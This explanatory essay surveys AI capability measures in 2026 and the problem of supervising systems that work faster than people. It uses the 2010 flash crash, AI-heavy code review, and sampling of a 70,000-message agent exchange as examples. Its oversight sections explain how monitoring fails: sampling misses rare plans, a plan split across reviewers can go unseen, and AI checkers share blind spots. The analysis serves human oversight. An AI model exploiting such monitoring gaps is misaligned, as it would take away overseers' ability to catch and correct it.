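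OpenAI won both divisions in 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the seven-hour algorithm final, the AI solved all five problems, while the twelve people solved only three between them. The AI spent hours stuck on two problems before solving them. Dębiak considered this new, because earlier systems had either found an answer quickly or failed to find one. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that its systems could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

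Everyone had the same time limit, but OpenAI could give its system more computing power, while people could not add to their own brainpower. OpenAI also sponsored the event. Outsiders can confirm the scores, but they must rely on the company's statement that it doesn't train its systems for particular contests.

### Problems with and without known answers

FrontierMath, a test from the research institute Epoch AI, has harder problems than any contest. Problems in its top level, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best AI system answered about 5% of the problems correctly. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

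The two scores come from different sets, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. This change can't explain much of the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the early score would have been only about 9% on the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems. But Epoch withheld the solutions to some problems, and a system could hardly reach 97.6% without solving most of those problems too. The marking covers only the final answer, so a high score doesn't show that the AI could have written a sound proof.

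Mathematicians already knew how to solve every Tier 4 problem. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best model solved two of them (3%) within the test's fixed budget. People score zero on this set because it includes only problems that nobody had solved, but that doesn't mean the model is a better mathematician than everyone who tried them. Some of the problems may have received little attention, and people had already solved many others that Erdős posed. The result also doesn't show what AI could do with a larger budget, and a company could spend far more on a single problem.

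### How METR measures a time horizon

A test score gives little idea of how large a job an AI system can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes at a stated success rate.

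METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

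P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's rating. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 1. The system then has a 50% chance on an 8-hour task, 80% on a 2-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks are often more consistent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it had failed would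 therefore often not help.

In 2025 the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, the last clear reading on METR's original scale. For Claude Mythos Preview, the next leading model, METR reported only a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original tasks as 1 second to 16 hours of human working time, so there are no tasks to fit the curve to beyond that point. Adding longer tasks requires a lot of skilled work, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

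*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, included much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure fits the earlier trend. Going from 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 would take about four and a half doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months. But the 110-minute and 40-hour values are based on different sets of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues say the models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

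### Fifty per cent and eighty per cent

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if its failures are obvious, as when a program crashes, but it is much less useful if someone has to redo the work to check it. Reliability also matters more when a job has several parts. If a job has five steps that must all succeed, it succeeds about 3% of the time when each step has a 50% chance, and about 33% of the time when each has an 80% chance.

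METR therefore also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview's as about 4 hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Naam argues that even the 80% figures greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests would give about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

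OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of its agents on longer research tasks. Fitting METR's kind of curve to them gives a rough idea of how the horizons have changed:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

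By this estimate, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are less certain because they are much shorter than the tasks used in the fit, but the October value agrees with Naam's adjusted figure. METR, by contrast, finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks.

The difference probably has several causes. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, but a researcher may give an agent vague instructions or a broken tool, problems that a more capable model doesn't necessarily solve. Naam made some allowance for them. The two sets of times are also for different people. METR's resemble those of a new employee, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the models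 improve, which would hide some of the progress.

OpenAI estimates that its own agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A time horizon averaged over such different jobs is a poor measure of how agents perform at any one of them.

### Agents as researchers

A research paper can't be tested on hidden data, so companies have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers did not know who had written them. One of three papers by an agent called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But conference reviews are noisy. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A company can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

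Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote the original papers review the agent's work. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for experiments, and access to the web.

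The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, though they thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including debugging their computers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

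The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do when those ideas didn't work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and then argued that no method of the kind could work, although it had over 100 hours left. A second AI model reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

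Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make a new contribution, although it used more realistic data.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had days. Some of the project's leaders, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the design. They have published much of the material so that others can judge it. Better models have appeared since, so the study cannot establish what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

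For its November update, METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging quality without an automatic check.

People still seem to supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's safety researchers, and those who refine models after their main training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the main training had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better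 at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

Agents can speed up research considerably without doing it alone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence.

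Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic said it could help competitors. The index also mainly covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

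### How fast the recent crossings were

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human, and Go programs took more than 30. In programming, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in online contests in 2022, and four years later OpenAI's system beat every finalist at AtCoder. At the historical average of 43 Elo points a year, a chess program would have needed about 30 years to improve from 1550, roughly the level of an ordinary tournament player, to Kasparov's best rating.

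At the Informatics Olympiad, OpenAI's entry rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th in one year. The contestants are the best young programmers in their countries, so this rise covers only a small part of the range of human ability. Chess programs, by comparison, took years to go from strong master to champion.

The length of this crossing depends heavily on the starting date. Researchers were trying to make computers write programs by the 1960s, and counting from then would make the crossing longer than the one in chess. The later start is fairer for comparing levels of skill, since the early systems could hardly have entered a contest, but it leaves out the decades researchers spent finding a method that worked.

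Once they had one, they could improve it quickly by adding computing power. The 32-fold increase that took Stockfish 8 from club level to above Carlsen's level would take about nine years at Nordhaus's rate. In the early 2020s developers increased the computing power used to train leading AI models about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 32-fold increase takes two and a half years. Chess programs and language models may not gain equally from extra computing power, but much of the difference in how fast they improved may have come from spending.

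Automatic marking also helped, because a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from the ones it gets right. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and where companies have worked hard to improve their models. It cautions that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

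These speeds are hard to compare more precisely because the scores do not share a unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A small improvement can take a model from 5% to nearly 100% on a test whose problems are about equally hard, but may add only a few points if their difficulty varies widely. Hours of human work are easier to understand, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much improvement as going from 20 hours to 40.

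Nobody has a scale that would show when machines overtake humans at open-ended research. The scores of 1 and 2 that Kirgis and colleagues report measure how far the papers fell below the standard of one conference, which also rejects most papers that people submit.

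## Supervising systems that work faster than people

People can rarely check systems in everyday use as closely as reviewers can study two AI-written papers, because the systems produce more than their supervisors can read and some act before a person could respond. Financial markets have had this problem for about twenty years, and software companies since about 2025.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

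By 2010 computer programs did much of the trading on American markets. The fastest belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces that day's crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company set a program to sell them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

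Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that nearly eight times as many contracts changed hands per minute during the crash as earlier in the day. Many of these trades were fast traders selling contracts to one another, but the program sold faster as volume rose. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price fell 5.1%. Buyers' standing orders shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

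At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, to 1,097. A good reader can read about 25 words in five seconds, so nobody could have used the pause to work out what was wrong. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buyers time to place new orders before the next sale.

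One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, but individual shares, which had no common pause, give a rough comparison. Many kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that trading firms' own automatic limits had led them to pull back from trading. Each limit protected the firm that set it, but when many firms withdrew at once, sellers could find hardly any buyers.

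Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they took the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could. The researchers recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading.

### Price jumps too brief for people

Smaller crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices for sudden jumps and falls. They counted an event if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds.

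*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of the study, compares these durations with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice and act. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a regular statistical pattern (a power law), which no longer held when the researchers included shorter events. They inferred that below about a second the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which programs reacting to one another set the price.

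In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) dispute that inference. They found 5,529 such events in the shares of the S&P 500 in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order, which a person could have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5%. Events were rarer in heavily traded shares such as Apple's, which have more waiting orders to absorb a large one. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) looked at several different years and also concluded that the supply of waiting orders matters most. The times in Braun's data are only to the nearest second, so they are weak evidence of what happened within a second.

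People disagree about who starts these events, but nobody claims that a person could stop one. Most do little lasting damage, though prices don't always return to their earlier level. Braun and colleagues found that the price change had almost completely reversed after one more trade in about a quarter of the events, but in about 30% of them less than a fifth of the change had reversed even after dozens of trades.

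### Halts and price limits

After the 2010 crash, regulators set limits that work without anyone watching. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, lists two. One banned "stub quotes", absurd prices such as a penny or $100,000 that some dealers entered because they had to quote a price but did not want to trade. The other, called limit up-limit down, keeps each share within a moving price band. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105, and if the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

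These limits have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and because the funds and their shares stopped and restarted at different times, dealers found it hard to tell what the funds were worth. In March 2020 an older rule, which stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, halted trading on four days. On three of them the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The pandemic had given people real reasons to sell, which a pause could not remove. An advisory committee had foreseen this problem after the 2010 crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's view that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short when important news arrives.

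According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, about a dozen of the brief events a day were still occurring in American shares some years later, and many traders had stopped tracking them. A move of 0.8% is well inside a 5% price band, so these events hardly show that the bands failed. Regulators had in effect chosen to tolerate errors of that size.

So people seem to have kept control of these markets by setting rules in advance, without checking each trade. But the program that sold the E-minis was also following such a rule, and so were the firms that withdrew. A good rule needs a reliable sign of trouble and a safe response to it. Exchanges have both, because a price that falls too fast is easy to detect and a short pause does most people little harm. They can also repair some of the damage afterwards, as they did when they cancelled some of the trades later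 on the day of the 2010 crash.

People also had time to learn from the crash. The crash and recovery took 36 minutes. The regulators published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after twelve days and their final report after 21 weeks. CME Group alone reviewed an hour of activity containing more than 3 million system messages. Most of the new rules came out of these investigations. If the crash had done permanent damage, people would have understood it too late to prevent that damage.

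### Code review at twice the volume

Traditionally, a programmer submits every software change as a "pull request", and colleagues read it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

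| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The 564 developers who were active for at least three months submitted 2.09 times as many changes as before. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and attributed part of this increase, a gain of about 1.46 times, to AI. The company had also grown, so total changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

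By these figures, the number of changes with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. For every 100 changes submitted before, 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, those 100 changes had become 310, and about 99 had no human reviewer. Over the same period, changes with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore reviewing more code than before, but the growth came from having more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

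The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, so less careful reading could keep the number of reversals down. The reversal count also misses faults that cause trouble later and code that becomes hard to maintain. The nearly steady merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the reviewers who decide what to merge had changed. But an approval without comment may follow a careful reading, and the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The records can't distinguish these possibilities.

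The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped review with written human comments, not because the company learned to review faster. Among merged changes that did receive a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase and about 73 hours in 2026.

Other projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, the rate fell only from about 50% to 40%, so part of the larger drop came from a change in which projects were sampled. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes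 in popular public projects, but warns that people may inspect code without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than changes written by people, though projects merged them faster.

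### Reading seventy thousand messages

Agents also write to one another. In one incident in July 2026, AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. At 30 seconds each, one person would need

70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours

to read them all, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours. Fifteen people could finish in a week, but each would see only a fifteenth of the exchange and might miss a plan that ran through several people's shares.

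Reading a random 1% of the messages would take one person about six hours. If 700 of all the messages showed something wrong, the sample would contain about seven of them, enough to alert the reader. If only ten did, the chance of finding even one would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but is likely to miss a rare, serious one.

### When checking is easier than producing

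People can sometimes check work that they could never have produced. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051 has to rule out 22 primes before reaching 83, if they try them in order. Anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97. When the number is several hundred digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but no known method can find the primes on today's machines.

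A mathematical proof can have the same advantage if its author writes it in a formal language. A program then confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however hard the proof was to find. A person still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every even number greater than 2 but mistakenly writes the statement about every positive even number less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the program will accept a worthless one-line proof. Checking the statement takes far less time than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows what the mathematician meant.

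A chess move that forces checkmate in two or three moves is easy to check, because a player can go through every reply. Most good moves only improve the position slightly, and winning the game afterwards is weak evidence that such a move was good, since the opponent may have made a mistake later. By the earlier calculation about human partners, it can take more than 900 games to detect an advantage of 10 Elo points.

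Programs are easy to check for some faults and very hard to check for others. One wrong answer proves that a program has a fault, but a program can give a thousand right answers and still have one. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Checking is hardest when the results come years later. Suppose a machine designs a barrier to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the design has a fatal weakness. The chance that no such flood comes in the first twenty years is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the barrier will probably look like a success for decades. To find out sooner, engineers must examine the reasoning behind the design, which takes much of the skill that went into it. The same applies to pension plans and economic policies, where even the eventual outcome may not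 show whether another plan would have done better.

### Using machines to check machines

When machines write more than people can check, the obvious answer is to have other machines check the output, since they can read as fast as machines write. The company that He and colleagues studied did this on a large scale. Machine checking helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the machine that wrote the output.

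Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and a checker catches 80% of faults of every kind. Ten faulty changes get through. A second checker that fails independently of the first would let through only two of those. Now suppose half of the faults are of a kind that neither checker can recognise. The first checker lets through those 25 and 5 of the others. Adding the second removes only 4 more, leaving 26. Babbage saw the same problem in human computers who worked from the same faulty tables, and KataGo never learned to rescue a surrounded ring by playing against itself. Two AI systems that learned from similar data may also miss the same faults.

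Someone must then check the checker, and if a third machine does it, that machine needs checking too. People can avoid an endless chain if the last checker is simple enough to understand. The core of a good proof checker may be only a few thousand lines long, so specialists can read it, and others can write their own versions and compare the results. An AI reviewer has no such core, so people can only test its behaviour, for example by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Even if it finds all of 300 planted faults, it may miss up to about 1% of faults of that kind, and the test gives no estimate for kinds nobody thought to plant.

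People can also have two different systems review the same work, then read only the cases where the systems disagree. This saves a lot of time, but people will miss the cases where both systems are wrong in the same way. They also have to tell which system is right when the two disagree, and participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when an AI's claims were false.

He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Such rules would be the closest equivalent in software to the limits on trading, but they are harder to write. An exchange can act on a falling price, while a harmful change to a program may look just like a harmless one until someone runs it.

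## Proposals to raise human ability

Rules set in advance and machine checkers do not make people any faster, so some people would prefer to raise human ability itself. Their proposals range from brain implants, which a few paralysed patients already use every day, to running copies of human brains on computers, which nobody can yet do.

### What brain implants can do now

A brain–computer interface records brain activity, and a program turns the recording into text or cursor movements. When a patient tries to talk, the program estimates which sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

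NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, an American with the paralysing disease ALS who uses a brain–computer implant at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he produced 1.96 million words with it in nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. By his own strict marking, the program got 53% of his sentences exactly right and another 26% mostly right. He corrected 13%, and the remaining 8% were wrong.

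The table converts typical speeds into bits, using the same estimate of 1 bit per character that gives a typist 10 bits per second.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, better of two patients | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| Harrell, repeating sentences aloud | 31 | 2.6 | under 1% |
| Harrell, repeating sentences silently | 50 | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| Harrell, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 | not measured |
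| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | 24% |
| Another speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 | 25% |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 | |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 | |

The typing result and the speed of 78 words a minute come from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and the speed of 62 comes from Brown University (2023). Both 2023 speech implants were faster than Harrell's, but they got about a quarter of the words wrong, and the faster one had a vocabulary of only about 1,000 words, compared with 125,000 for Harrell's. Since 2023, researchers have made speech implants much more accurate and practical, but hardly any faster.

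Elon Musk's company Neuralink claims faster cursor control than Harrell's 2.9 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports the company's statement that several of its 21 patients had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second of an ordinary mouse user. Neuralink's figures have not been peer reviewed. They also don't compare exactly with the figures for text, because a cursor test counts bits by how quickly someone hits targets on a screen. Neuralink's patients type at up to 40 words a minute, and the company is aiming for 140 in a speech trial that FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as running until October 2028.

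A competitor, Paradromics, announced in September 2026 that its first trial patient had chatted with her grandchildren by phone. Adeen Flinker, a neuroscientist not involved in the trial, told News India Times (*She lost her voice*) that Paradromics' device is an important step towards wireless implants. Harrell still needs a cable attached to his head, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the equipment.

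These are large gains for someone who cannot speak, but none of these patients yet communicates in words as fast as a healthy person talks.

### Is communication the bottleneck?

Musk wants implants to let people communicate much faster than they can by speaking. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he argued that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for people. For an AI that communicates at terabits per second, he said, talking to a person who communicates at bits per second is "like talking to a tree". He said more electrodes and better signal processing would raise the human rate to 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. He acknowledged that condensing a thought into a few words may help people work out what matters in it, and that a faster connection would probably make them wordier.

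Neuralink claimed 10 bits per second in January 2026. Reaching a million by August 2029 would take nearly 17 doublings in 43 months, or one every two and a half months, which is faster than even METR's time horizons for AI have been growing.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, so a telephone would work just as well. They think he has fallen for a common illusion. Because a person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as if all thousand are already there, waiting to be expressed, when in fact they come one at a time.

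Their prediction goes somewhat further than their evidence, because they measured people using their hands, eyes and voices. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist, and that experiments would have to determine its size. The paper nevertheless predicts diminishing returns. An implant may detect a word that the patient is only considering, reading silently or deliberately holding back. Only the patient can decide which of these words they want to say, and they make that decision at the usual human speed.

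mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes a simpler objection. Bonobos take in and put out information at about the same rate as people do, so the difference in intelligence must come from what happens in between.

The developers' best-argued reply comes from Matt Angle, the founder of Paradromics, which makes implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second but denies that this makes fast implants pointless. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss most of the fun. Controlling a body takes far more information than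 choosing what to do with it. Angle calculates that describing just 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes

14 × log2(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is a good argument for building better artificial limbs and eyes. It gives little support to Musk's claim about keeping up with AI, since Angle agrees that decisions are slow. In *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* he reports that his company's device carried more than 200 bits per second from the hearing area of a sheep's brain. That figure shows how much the hardware can record but does not measure how fast a sheep or a person can think.

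A faster outgoing connection would also do little to help a person supervise a machine. The supervisor needs to send only one bit to approve the machine's plan, but may need days of reading and thought to judge whether it deserves approval. Nobody has shown that an implant speeds up either reading or thought.

### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection aims at ability itself. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and can test the embryos before choosing one to implant. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much intelligence parents could add by choosing the embryo with the best genetic prediction. They measured the gain in IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical spread between people, is 15. In simple form,

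expected gain = E(N) × s

where s is the spread of predicted IQ among the embryos, and E(N) is how far the best of N random draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average, in standard deviations.

They took s to be at most 7.5 points. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. They assumed that common genetic differences with simple additive effects explain up to half of that, and about half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings. A quarter of 225 is 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. For ten embryos, E(N) is 1.54, so the gain is

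1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

A hundred embryos would raise it only to 18.8, because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

These figures are upper limits, since they assume that geneticists know the effect of every relevant gene. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues examined real predictors in 2019 and estimated the likely gain at about 2.5 points. The formula gives a similar answer. A predictor that explains 5% of the differences between people has a spread of only about 2.4 points among siblings. With five embryos, E(N) is 1.16, so the gain is 2.8 points. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In most of the large families the team studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

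Companies sell such predictions anyway. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American firm Heliospect was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claiming gains of more than six IQ points. Choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by six points only if the predictor explained about 14% of the differences in IQ between people, and did so among siblings, where such predictors often perform worse. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering genetic scores for embryos as a clinical service, and British law does not allow parents to select embryos for intelligence. Any children born from embryos chosen this way are too young to show whether the predictions were right.

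An embryo chosen in late 2026 would become an 18-year-old in 2045 and perhaps a trained researcher in the early 2050s. Shulman and Bostrom also considered breeding several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born, which would be possible if scientists could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells. Choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same with human cells is much harder, and the child would still need two decades to grow up.

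### Drugs and training

Drugs work within hours but do little for healthy people. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved scores on mental tests by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved them by 0.21, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ-like scale, modafinil or methylphenidate would add about two or three points while the drug lasted.

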